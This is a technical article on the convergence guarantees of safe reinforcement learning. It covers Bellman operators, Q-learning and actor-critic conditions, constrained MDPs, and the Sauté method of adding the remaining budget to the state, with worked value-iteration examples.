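# Convergence guarantees of safe reinforcement learning with augmented state spaces

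## Markov states, safety constraints and what convergence theorems require

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error and must keep some measure of harm within a limit. A vehicle may look for the fastest route, for example, but it cannot burn more fuel than its tank holds. One common way to handle such a limit is to add a variable to the state that the agent observes, most simply the amount of the allowance that remains. The constrained problem then looks like an unconstrained one, which is useful because mathematicians have proved that several standard algorithms converge on unconstrained problems, and to what. Those proofs rest on assumptions about the state, the reward and how the agent gathers data, and adding a variable can cause any of these assumptions to fail.

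### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) with |r(s, a)| ≤ r_max, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1). At each step t, the agent observes the state s_t, chooses an action a_t and receives the reward r(s_t, a_t). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s_t, a_t). The process is called Markov because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

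A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton dissertation, distinguishes Markov policies, which use only the current state, from general policies, which may use the whole history of states, actions and rewards. A Markov policy is stationary if its rule stays the same over time. It is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, and randomised if it assigns probabilities to several.

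The discounted return of a trajectory is r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …, and V∗(s) denotes the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state s. To find V∗, one works with the Bellman operator T, which turns a function V on the states into a new function TV by looking one step ahead:

(TV)(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The Bellman optimality equation is V∗ = TV∗. It means that the best value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.

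The operator T is a γ-contraction, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take two bounded functions V and W, and let ‖V − W‖ be the largest gap between them over all states. For any two functions f and g of the action, |max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|: if a maximises f, then max f − max g ≤ f(a) − g(a), and the same holds with f and g exchanged. Apply this to the square brackets in TV and TW. The rewards cancel, which leaves

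|(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| ≤ γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) |V(s′) − W(s′)| ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

since the probabilities sum to one. The bound on the rewards enters quietly. It ensures that T turns bounded functions into bounded functions, and that V∗ itself lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). A reward of minus infinity, which is one natural way to forbid something, would take the problem outside the argument.

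By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T has exactly one fixed point, V∗, and value iteration, which starts from any bounded V_0 and sets V_{k+1} = TV_k, satisfies ‖V_k − V∗‖ ≤ γ^k ‖V_0 − V∗‖. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut the initial error to less than a hundredth; with γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees this only after 459. When the state and action sets are finite, an agent that knows V∗ can act optimally without memory or randomization. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites Martin Puterman's textbook for the standard theorem that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal in this case.

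### Q-learning from a table

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, meant to approximate the optimal value Q∗(s, a) of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the one entry it has just tried:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α_t [ r(s_t, a_t) + γ max_b Q(s_{t+1}, b) − Q(s_t, a_t) ]

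The step size α_t is between 0 and 1. The bracketed term, averaged over the possible next states, equals the Bellman operator's value for that entry minus the entry's current value. Q-learning is therefore a noisy version of value iteration that updates one entry at a time, and its convergence proof uses the same contraction.

*Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (Kara, Saldi and Yüksel, 2021) reviews the conditions under which the Q-table converges to Q∗ with probability one. The state and action sets must be finite, and the agent must visit every pair (s, a) infinitely often. For each pair, the step sizes used at its visits must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as needed from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. A step size of 1/k at the k-th visit satisfies both conditions.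 A constant step size fails the second, and 1/k² fails the first, so an entry may stop short of its correct value.

Whether the step sizes meet their condition depends on when the agent visits each state-action pair. Suppose the step size is 1/t at time t, on a global clock, and the agent visits some pair only at times 1, 4, 9, 16, …. It visits the pair infinitely often, yet the step sizes at those visits sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, had to deal with this gap when he wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. To ensure that each pair recurs often enough, his theorem assumes step sizes 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, and a fixed behaviour policy under which the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other and does not move in a rigid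 cycle. The lower limit of 2/3 is an artefact of the proof technique.

In problems with terminal states, an agent may be unable to keep revisiting every state-action pair. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) treats a case in which episodes restart only when the agent reaches a terminal state. If the agent entered a set of non-terminal states with no way out, it would visit every pair outside that set only finitely many times, and no choice of step sizes could then satisfy the convergence condition. A state variable that only decreases, such as an allowance, raises the same difficulty because the agent can return to its high values only after a restart.

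Convergence theorems also require the Markov property, though lists of assumptions often leave it implicit. Kara and colleagues consider an agent that runs Q-learning on observations that omit part of the true state. The next observation then depends on more than the present one, so the standard proofs no longer apply directly. Even if the iteration converges, it is not obvious which decision problem the limit solves. They prove convergence when the observation is a coarse rounding of a continuous state, but they need a separate argument for this and another to show that the limit is a good solution.

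At best, the guarantee is asymptotic, and convergence can be slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts the geometric convergence of exact dynamic programming with the sublinear guarantees for learning from samples, and notes that global guarantees are absent outside the tabular setting.

### Why the critic must learn faster than the actor

Actor-critic methods simultaneously learn a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the current policy's values (the critic). They adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that improves performance according to the critic's estimate.

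In actor-critic methods, every change to the policy changes the values that the critic is trying to estimate. If the actor moves as fast as the critic, the critic's estimates become outdated, and the actor then follows a gradient computed from them. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore give the critic a step size α_k and the actor a smaller one, β_k. Both must satisfy the same sum conditions as in Q-learning. In addition, the sum of (β_k/α_k)^d must be finite for some d > 0, which forces the ratio towards zero. For example, α_k = k^(−0.6) and β_k = 1/k meet these conditions. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) explains that the actor looks nearly constant on the critic's timescale, while the critic looks as if it has already converged on the actor's timescale. A proof can therefore first show that the critic converges to the right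 values for a fixed policy, then take those values as given and establish where the actor goes.

The same 2026 paper also describes a variant in which the actor updates faster than the critic. This variant's updates follow value iteration, whereas the usual arrangement, where the critic is faster, resembles policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. The usual proofs require a clear separation between the two speeds.

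The conclusion is weaker than the one for Q-learning. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that, for one type of critic, the gradient of the long-run average performance comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, meaning that the lower limit of its size is zero with probability one. For a second type, they show only that the gradient's size repeatedly falls below a tolerance, though a suitable setting of the critic can make that tolerance arbitrarily small. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, no small change of θ brings a first-order gain. Such a point may be the best policy, but it may also be a saddle point or a local optimum well below the best.

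Stronger results exist where the problem has more structure. Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, assume that the fast update, averaged over the noise, is a contraction for every fixed value of the slow parameters. Under this assumption, they give explicit bounds on how closely the fast process tracks its moving target. In their actor-critic application, the shortfall in value relative to the best policy in a restricted class shrinks like (log k)/k, but this rate depends on the optimum lying on a face of a box of allowed parameters and on the updates pushing firmly towards that face.

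Published proofs also warrant caution. Zhang recalls that a peer-reviewed 2012 paper by Thomas Degris and colleagues, on actor-critic learning from another policy's data, has an erratum indicating that one of the paper's major results was entirely wrong.

### Three ways to limit a cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a safety cost c(s, a) and a budget B. Let C be the total cost of a trajectory, c(s_0, a_0) + γ_c c(s_1, a_1) + γ_c² c(s_2, a_2) + …, where the cost discount γ_c may equal 1 if episodes end. C is random because the environment, and perhaps the policy, is random, so "C must stay within B" can mean several things.

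An expectation constraint requires E[C] ≤ B, so trajectories with low C can offset those with high C. An almost-sure constraint requires C ≤ B with probability one. Tail-risk constraints fall between these two and limit the upper tail of the distribution of C. A chance constraint allows C to exceed B with probability at most δ. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the mean of C over the worst trajectories, such as the worst 5%.

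Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 on 90% of trajectories and 10 on the rest, and the budget is 2. Its expected cost is 1, so it satisfies the expectation constraint. It satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 but violates one with δ = 0.05. Its mean cost over the worst 10% of trajectories is 10, five times the budget, and it violates the almost-sure constraint.

If costs can be negative, it also matters when the limit applies, because the running total can exceed the limit and later fall back below it. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that must hold with probability one at every step. In their fuel example, burning fuel is a cost and refuelling is a negative cost, but a car that runs out halfway cannot reach a filling station at the end of the route. When costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a limit on the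 final total is already a limit at every step. McMahan and Zhu also prove that an optimal policy under an expectation or chance constraint can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount, and that shrinking the budget to compensate can sacrifice arbitrarily much reward.

### When the original state is too little

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong using an example with one state and two actions. Left gives a reward of 1, incurs a cost of 1 and keeps the agent in the same state. Right gives no reward, incurs no cost and ends the episode. The cost budget is 2, there is no discounting, and the constraint must hold almost surely.

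A stationary policy on this state is a single number p, the probability of Left. If p is positive, the agent plays Left three times in a row, and so overspends, with probability p³ > 0. The only safe stationary policy therefore has p = 0 and earns 0, while the plan Left, Left, Right is also safe and earns 2. With a budget of B units the gap is B, so the loss from ignoring history grows without limit as the budget grows. A chance constraint reduces this gap but does not remove it. With δ = 0.05, the condition p³ ≤ 0.05 allows p up to about 0.37, which gives an expected reward p/(1 − p) of about 0.58, still far below 2.

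The agent in this example needs to know only the time, since it could play Left at the first two steps and Right at the third. But if Left costs 1 with probability one half and nothing otherwise, the agent can earn more by tracking its accumulated cost. Three plays of Left then cost 3 with probability 1/8, so an agent that knows only the time must still stop after two and earns 2. An agent that knows its accumulated cost can continue until the second unit of cost arrives, which takes four plays on average, for an average reward of 4. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that, under anytime constraints, policies that use only the current state and the time can be arbitrarily suboptimal, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

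In the original example under an expectation constraint, the policy with p = 2/3 plays Left twice per episode on average, so its expected cost and expected reward are both 2. No policy, with or without memory, can achieve a higher expected reward under this constraint. The policy still exceeds the cost limit in (2/3)³ = 8/27 of episodes, or about 30%, which an expectation constraint permits.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Castellano and colleagues cite it from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*: under expectation constraints, stationary randomised policies on the original state do as well as policies with full memory. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof for finite problems in which reward and cost share one discount factor. For any policy, define the occupancy measure

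ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking a in s. Expected return and expected cost are both linear functions of ν, so two policies with the same ν are equally good and equally expensive. Now take any history-dependent policy and build a stationary one that picks a in s with probability ν(s, a)/Σ_b ν(s, b). The flow of probability into each state gives a linear equation for the share of time spent there. Both policies satisfy the same equation, and because γ < 1 it has only one solution. The two occupancy measures therefore coincide.

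The argument cannot cover almost-sure constraints because averages over time and chance do not determine what happens on a single trajectory. In the Left/Right example, the plan Left, Left, Right and the policy with p = 2/3 both play Left twice and Right once on average, so they have the same undiscounted occupancies, but the plan never overspends and the policy often does.

Randomisation, however, is essential under an expectation constraint. In the example, one of the two deterministic stationary policies plays Left forever, at infinite cost, and the other earns nothing. Only a little randomisation is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible discounted problem with M such constraints has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. Under anytime constraints, randomisation is unnecessary if a policy may depend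 on past costs. McMahan and Zhu show that one can then replace any randomised policy with a deterministic one that never costs more and earns at least as much.

The theorem for expectation constraints also has limits. According to *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), matching occupancy measures typically requires a discount factor or special structure, such as a process that is sure to end. The theorem also concerns a constraint that applies only at the start. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected future cost to stay within a state-dependent limit after every reachable history. In their example, the process begins in one of two states with equal probability and passes from either to a common third state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is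 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A stationary policy can never take that action and earns 0, while a policy that takes it only after the second starting state earns γ/2. Gan and Mandal solve such problems with an operator on sets of achievable reward-cost pairs. This operator is not a contraction in general, so they prove convergence by other means.

For the almost-sure constraint, Castellano and colleagues add the agent's remaining budget to the state and reduce it by one for each unit of cost. In the Left/Right example, the state is then 2, 1 or 0, and "Left while the budget is positive, Right at zero" is a stationary policy. McMahan and Zhu instead add the accumulated cost to the state, and conclude that any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve the enlarged problem when each action has only finitely many possible costs. Both constructions restore the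 Markov property, but they also increase the number of states, change which states the agent can revisit, and may require penalties larger than any fixed reward bound r_max. These changes raise the question of whether the convergence theorems for value iteration, Q-learning and actor-critic methods apply unchanged.

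## The remaining budget as a state variable and its Bellman equation

Control theorists were tracking remaining budgets before reinforcement learning researchers did. Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005), in *Nonlinear Control Synthesis Under Double Constraints*, study how to steer a linear system into a target set despite an unknown but bounded disturbance. The control u must stay within a fixed range at every moment, and its total effort, a weighted integral of ‖u‖² over time, must not exceed a reserve, such as a fuel supply. They make the remaining reserve k an extra state variable, which falls as the controller uses effort. Because effort is never negative, requiring k ≥ 0 at every moment is the same as limiting total effort to the initial reserve. The best control then depends on the time, the position and k, and the value function solves a dynamic programming equation in these three variables.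 The equation has a boundary condition at k = 0, because the controller must then stay off and only the disturbance acts.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Sauté RL*, where the dynamics are random and the agent does not know them in advance. The method, whose name is short for "safety augmented", aims to satisfy an almost-sure constraint on the total cost C.

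### From one limit to a limit at every step

The construction assumes that the safety cost c(s, a) is never negative. Let C_t be the discounted cost up to and including step t:

C_t = c(s_0, a_0) + γ_c c(s_1, a_1) + … + γ_c^t c(s_t, a_t)

Since C_t never falls, C ≤ B holds exactly when C_t ≤ B at every step t. Each of the new constraints applies to a particular step, so a penalty can be attached to that step, though Sootla and colleagues concede that replacing one constraint with infinitely many seems odd. The two forms remain equivalent when the constraints must hold with probability one, because if each condition in a sequence holds with probability one, they all hold together with probability one. If costs could be negative, the step-by-step version would be a stricter condition, the anytime constraint.

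The obvious variable to track is the unspent part of the original budget, w_t = B − C_t. Its update is w_t = w_{t−1} − γ_c^t c(s_t, a_t), which contains the time t, so the agent would also need a clock. Sootla and colleagues remove the clock by rescaling. They define z_t = w_{t−1}/γ_c^t, with w_{−1} = B, and obtain

z_{t+1} = (w_{t−1} − γ_c^t c(s_t, a_t)) / γ_c^{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t)) / γ_c,  z_0 = B

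The rescaled variable z_t is the budget for the rest of the trajectory if discounting restarts at step t. In the Left/Right example with B = 2 and γ_c temporarily set to 0.9, playing Left twice takes z from 2 to 1.11 and then to 0.12. The two plays cost 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the original units, which leaves 0.1, and dividing by 0.9² = 0.81 rescales this to 0.12. Since the scaling factor is positive, z_{t+1} ≥ 0 exactly when C_t ≤ B.

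The last step moves the constraint into the reward. Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost. With the reward equal to minus that cost, their reshaped reward is

r_n(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

In the ideal version, an infinite penalty rules out exceeding the budget. A finite penalty n keeps the reward bounded, as the contraction proof requires, and the resulting problem approaches the ideal version as n grows.

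Under this definition, the reward at step t depends on z_t, which reflects only the costs before t. An action that exceeds the budget therefore still earns its ordinary reward, and the penalty starts one step later. In a problem that never ends, the penalty recurs at every later step, because non-negative costs cannot bring z back above zero, and its discounted sum is −n/(1 − γ). But in an episodic problem, an agent that first exceeds the budget on its last action receives no penalty. OmniSafe (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, avoids this by updating the budget before choosing between the task reward and the penalty, so the penalty applies in the same step that exceeds the budget.

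A wrapper around the environment appends z to the observation and replaces the reward, while the learning algorithm stays the same. Sootla and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to "sauté" any reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Why the enlarged process is stationary

The enlarged problem has states (s, z) and the transition probabilities

P̃(s′, z′ | s, z, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if z′ = (z − c(s, a))/γ_c, and 0 otherwise

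The update does not depend on the time t, so the same rule applies at every step. Sootla and colleagues call the update "time-independent", but they later describe the transitions as "Markovian and non-stationary" and add that this simplifies the development of algorithms. "Non-stationary" is probably a slip for "stationary", since a rule that changed over time would make that harder. The value of z changes during an episode, as other state variables do, but stationarity only requires the rule for these changes to stay the same. Two later papers, Yu, Bae and Lee's *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) and Brahmanage and Kumar's *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), write the enlarged process with a fixed transition rule.

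Yu and colleagues note that a learner that builds a model of the environment has to estimate only the original probabilities P, because the new coordinate changes in a known, deterministic way. Experience at one budget level is also informative about the others. Brahmanage and Kumar, who learn from a fixed dataset, draw a random budget for each recorded transition and compute the next budget, which turns one observation into examples at many budget levels.

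### What the theorem proves

Theorem 2(a) of the Sauté paper rests on three assumptions about the enlarged problem:

- The reshaped reward r_n is bounded, measurable and upper semicontinuous in (s, z, a). Upper semicontinuity means that a small move away from a point may lower the reward abruptly but may not raise it abruptly.
- The action set is compact, which for a set of real vectors means closed and bounded.
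- The transitions are weakly continuous. A small change in (s, z, a) then causes only a small change in the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state (s′, z′).

The original statement also requires non-negative task costs, or equivalently non-positive rewards. This requirement is harmless in an infinite-horizon discounted problem, because subtracting a constant K from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, K/(1 − γ).

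Under these assumptions, for every finite n there is a function V_n with

V_n(s, z) = max_a [ r_n(s, z, a) + γ E V_n(s′, z′) ]

and some optimal policy chooses its action from s and z alone. The agent needs no other record of the past.

Sootla and colleagues prove this by checking that the enlarged problem meets the conditions of theorems in *Discrete-time Markov control processes with discounted unbounded costs* (Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak, 1992). Those theorems also require that some policy have a finite expected cost from every starting state, which a finite n guarantees. They imply that a policy is optimal exactly when its value function satisfies the Bellman equation.

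*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reworks the proof for finite action sets, because each action in its application is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. In terms of rewards, all of which are at most zero, the argument starts value iteration from V_0 = 0. Each sweep adds one more step of reward, so the values never increase, and they tend to a limit U. Semicontinuity lets us exchange the limit and the maximum over actions, so U satisfies the Bellman equation. A policy that acts greedily on U has value at least U. No policy can have value greater than U, because no policy's value exceeds the k-step value for any k. U is therefore the optimal value function.

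This proof does not use the contraction property, so that it can cover unbounded costs. As a result, it gives no rate of convergence, and it identifies the optimal value function only as the largest non-positive solution of the Bellman equation, which may have other solutions. For a finite penalty n, the contraction argument from the previous section gives both uniqueness and a rate. The absolute value of the reshaped reward is at most max(r_max, n), so the Bellman operator on (s, z) has exactly one bounded fixed point, and k sweeps of value iteration multiply the initial error by at most γ^k.

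Sootla and colleagues infer from the theorem that critic-based methods can be used with guaranteed convergence "under standard assumptions". This goes further than the proof, which establishes only that a fixed point exists and that a policy on (s, z) attains it. Whether a particular algorithm finds that fixed point depends on the algorithm's own convergence theorem, whose conditions still have to be checked on the augmented problem. Exact value iteration meets its conditions immediately. Q-learning needs a finite table and infinitely many visits to every triple (s, z, a), but Sootla and colleagues assume continuous states and actions. Even if the original states are finite, with discounting, a cost that is always 0 or 1 can produce up to 2^t different budgets after t steps. An actor-critic theorem of the kind Konda and Tsitsiklis proved would at best guarantee convergence to a stationary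 point, which may not be the optimal policy that Theorem 2(a) describes.

### Jumps in the reward

Sootla and colleagues' assumption about the reshaped reward requires slightly more than the continuous, bounded task cost they say is enough. The reshaped reward is r(s, a) at z = 0 and −n just below it. Upper semicontinuity allows the reward to drop there but not to rise, so −n ≤ r(s, a) must also hold for every state and action.

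The inequality is easy to satisfy but also easy to overlook. OmniSafe's documentation describes the reward after overspending as zero or less. Zero satisfies the inequality when task rewards are never negative. But if the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, zero is better than the task reward, and an agent far from the goal does better by overspending on purpose.

Whether the penalty applies at z = 0 also matters. Ji and colleagues apply it as soon as z ≤ 0, and OmniSafe's code likewise treats only budgets strictly above zero as safe. The reward then jumps up as z rises above zero, so it is not upper semicontinuous for any penalty worse than the ordinary rewards. Ji and colleagues nevertheless assume semicontinuity in z.

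An optimal action may not exist if an exhausted budget counts as overspent. Suppose the agent makes one decision, picking a number a between 0 and 1, and receives a reward of a and incurs a cost of a. The budget is 1/2, there is no cost discount, and the penalty is large. If an exhausted budget counts as safe, the best choice is a = 1/2. If it counts as overspent, every a below 1/2 is safe, but a larger safe choice always exists and earns more, so there is no optimal action. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so a best token always exists, and the contraction argument can instead establish the Bellman equation of Ji and colleagues for finite n.

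### Jumps in the cost

Weak continuity requires the safety cost c to be continuous, although the Sauté paper does not state this explicitly. The next budget z′ = (z − c(s, a))/γ_c is a deterministic function of s, z and a, so the expected value of the bounded continuous function arctan(z′) is arctan((z − c(s, a))/γ_c). Under weak continuity, this value must vary continuously with s and a, which it does only if c does. Sootla and colleagues give a Gaussian transition with continuous mean and variance as a case that satisfies the assumption. Such a transition makes the distribution of s′ vary continuously, but z′ also needs a continuous cost.

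A cost that is 1 inside a danger zone and 0 outside it therefore breaks the assumption on a continuous state space, even if the robot moves smoothly. The cost is continuous in only some of the paper's own test problems. In the pendulum tasks, it declines linearly to zero at both edges of the dangerous range of angles, so it is continuous. In the Reacher task, where a robot arm must avoid a region around a point, the printed formula sets the cost to 100 − 50d at distances d up to 0.5 and to 0 beyond that, so the cost jumps from 75 to 0. In the Safety Gym tasks, the robot incurs a cost for every step it spends in a marked area, so the cost also jumps at the area's edge.

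The Bellman equation may still hold in such problems, because the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. With finitely many actions, the contraction argument does not need continuity, because some action always attains the maximum. It requires only measurability, a technical condition that ensures expectations are well defined and that any cost met in practice satisfies. Continuity is needed when there are infinitely many actions, because the maximum might not exist without it.

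Even with a continuous range of actions and a 0/1 cost, a best action exists if the edge of the danger zone counts as safe and the original transitions are weakly continuous. Provided that −n ≤ r(s, a) everywhere, V_n never decreases as the remaining budget z grows. When the edge is safe, a small change in state or action can raise the cost abruptly but cannot lower it abruptly, so the next budget, and with it the value, can drop abruptly but not rise abruptly. The Bellman operator therefore preserves upper semicontinuity, which ensures that a best action exists. If the edge counts as dangerous, there may be no best action, because the agent may do better the closer it gets to the edge without touching it, as in the example with a budget of 1/2.

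### Discounted costs magnify errors in the budget

Rescaling the budget removes the need to include time in the state, but it also makes the budget update magnify differences. If two copies of the process incur the same costs but start with budgets ε apart, their budgets differ by ε/γ_c after one step and by ε/γ_c^t after t steps. With γ_c = 0.99, the gap grows by a factor of about 152 after 500 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, so an initial error of 0.01 in the tracked budget grows to about 1.5 by step 500.

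The Bellman operator is still a γ-contraction in the sup norm, because the largest gap between two value functions over all states and budgets bounds their gap at whichever budget an action leads to. Exact value iteration is therefore unaffected. Problems arise when a grid or a neural network stores V_n approximately. Where V_n is smooth in z, an error in the current budget affects the value k steps ahead with weight (γ/γ_c)^k. This weight stays constant over time if the two discounts are equal and grows if γ_c is smaller than γ.

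These errors have a more limited effect when measured in the original units. An initial error of ε is equivalent to enforcing a budget of B + ε, however long the episode lasts. Rounding z by up to δ at every step shifts the effective budget by at most δ(1 + γ_c + γ_c² + …) = δ/(1 − γ_c), which is 100δ for γ_c = 0.99. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 rounds z by up to 0.005, so the effective budget could be off by up to 0.5.

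Correct budgets also grow. If an agent spends nothing for 500 steps, its z rises by the same factor of 152, which makes z an awkward input for a neural network. If no step costs more than c_max, the discounted cost of an entire future is at most c_max/(1 − γ_c), which Brahmanage and Kumar take as the largest budget worth considering. With c_max = 1 and γ_c = 0.99, this ceiling is 100, and an untouched budget of 10 reaches it after 230 steps. From then on the agent cannot overspend, so capping z at the ceiling does not change the problem. All negative budgets can also share a single "overspent" state, since none can recover and all bring the same penalty. The update still expands errors between zero and the ceiling.

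Sootla and colleagues define the cost discount γ_c as strictly between 0 and 1, but they set it to 1 for Sauté in all their experiments, which avoids the issue by reducing the update to subtraction. Theorem 2(a) still applies, because γ_c enters the enlarged problem only through the transition. They also divide costs by B so that z starts at 1, and they state that z then always lies between 0 and 1. This holds if γ_c = 1 and the agent has not overspent. With a smaller γ_c, unspent budget can raise z above 1.

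OmniSafe keeps the discount and, for an episode of at most T steps, replaces a budget B on the plain sum of costs with B(1 − γ_c^T)/((1 − γ_c)T). The two limits agree if costs arrive evenly, but otherwise they can differ widely. With B = 25, T = 1,000 and γ_c = 0.99, the converted budget is about 2.5. A trajectory with a cost of 1 at each of its first three steps has a plain total of only 3, but its discounted cost of 2.97 exceeds the converted budget. A trajectory with no cost in the first 500 steps and a cost of 1 at each of the last 500 meets the converted budget with a discounted cost of 0.65, although its plain total is 500. The formula divides by 1 − γ_c, so it does not work for γ_c = 1, the setting in the Sauté experiments.

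### Value iteration on the Left/Right example

In the Left/Right example, Left earns 1 and costs 1, and Right ends the episode. Let the budget be 2, with γ = 0.9, γ_c = 1 and a penalty of n = 2. The original problem has a single state, so the enlarged one has only the budgets 2, 1 and 0 and the overspent state, here written as "over". The Bellman equations are:

V(2) = max(1 + 0.9 V(1), 0)
V(1) = max(1 + 0.9 V(0), 0)
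V(0) = max(1 + 0.9 V(over), 0)
V(over) = max(−2 + 0.9 V(over), −2)

In each pair, the first entry is the value of Left and the second that of Right. An agent that has overspent does best to play Right, take the penalty once and end the episode, so V(over) = −2. Value iteration from zero gives:

| Sweep | V(2) | V(1) | V(0) | V(over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
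| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

After one sweep, Left looks attractive at every budget because the values do not yet reflect the penalty. The penalty's effect then spreads up one budget level per sweep. The second sweep corrects V(0), the third V(1) and the fourth V(2), after which the values stop changing. The final values for budgets 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1.9, and the greedy policy plays Left while the budget is positive and Right at zero.

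Value iteration reaches the exact values after four sweeps because every play of Left uses up budget, so the agent never returns to an earlier budget level. If Left costs 1 only half the time, the agent can stay at the same level, and value iteration approaches the exact values without reaching them. For a large enough penalty, V(1) = 1 + 0.9 · ½ V(1), which gives 1.82, and V(2) = 1 + 0.45 V(2) + 0.45 V(1), which gives 3.31. In this case, the wrapper must subtract the cost that occurred, because the state and action no longer determine it.

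The stricter rule counts an exhausted budget as overspent, which changes the solution to the original example. The agent can play Left only once without overspending, and the value of a budget of 2 falls from 1.9 to 1. When costs are whole numbers, starting with a budget of 2.5 restores the intended limit of 2.

The penalty n must also be large enough. At budget 0, Left is worth 1 − 0.9n, so Right is at least as good only if n ≥ 10/9. With n = 1, the reshaped reward is still upper semicontinuous, and value iteration still converges to the unique solution of the Bellman equation. But V(0) is now 0.1, and the optimal policy plays Left a third time and exceeds the budget.

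## Finite penalties, infinite penalties and feasible actions

A convergence theorem for the reshaped problem guarantees at most that an algorithm finds the best policy for a given penalty n, and that policy may still exceed the safety budget. The Sauté paper's safety guarantee assumes an infinite penalty, but the contraction argument does not apply in that case. Algorithms therefore use a finite n, and the safety guarantee applies only as far as the finite-penalty problem resembles the infinite-penalty one.

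### The limit of growing penalties

Sootla and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem is also optimal for the original problem under the almost-sure constraint, provided its expected return is finite. A policy that has any positive probability of exceeding the safety budget has an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy with a finite expected return stays within the budget with probability one. Among policies that stay within the budget, the reshaped return equals the original return, so the best policy for one problem is also the best for the other. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, the theorem doesn't apply, and a nearly safe policy has the same expected return of minus infinity as a very unsafe one.

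Theorem 2(b) shows that, as the penalty n grows, the optimal value V_n converges at each augmented state to V_∞, the optimal value under an infinite penalty. V_n never increases with n, because a larger penalty cannot raise any policy's return. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. At states where the agent cannot avoid exceeding the safety budget, V_n falls without limit.

The first of Sootla and colleagues' two caveats is that V_∞ need not satisfy the Bellman equation without further assumptions, because the limiting reward is unbounded. The equation does hold in the setting of their theorem, where every state has the same compact action set, if values of minus infinity are allowed. A sequence of best actions, one for each n, has a convergent subsequence because the action set is compact. By semicontinuity and the monotone decrease of V_n, the limit of that subsequence attains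 the maximum in the limiting equation. But the equation can have several solutions. In a problem that never ends, one of them is the function that equals minus infinity everywhere.

The second caveat is that an optimal policy for a large n usually approximates the safe policy well, though not in every setting, and even a close approximation may be unsafe. Suppose a robot with no budget left picks a speed a between 0 and 1, earns a reward of a, and crashes with probability a². Let m be the discounted sum of the penalties after a crash, which is proportional to n. The robot maximises a − ma², so for large m its best speed is 1/(2m), which has a value of 1/(4m). As n grows, both tend to zero, matching the safe policy's speed and value, but the crash probability, 1/(4m²), is positive for every finite n.

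This cannot happen with finitely many augmented states and actions, because there are then only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. As n grows, each unsafe policy eventually becomes worse than the best safe one, so some finite n is large enough, though its size depends on the problem.

### How large the penalty must be

In the Left/Right example with γ = 0.9, any n above 1.11 deters an agent with no remaining budget from playing Left. If Left causes damage only with probability p and the episode otherwise ends, Left is worth 1 − 0.9pn. Then n must exceed 1/(0.9p), which is about 1,111 for p = 0.001. No single n works for every problem, because the agent still prefers Left when p is below 1/(0.9n). An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate the threshold in advance.

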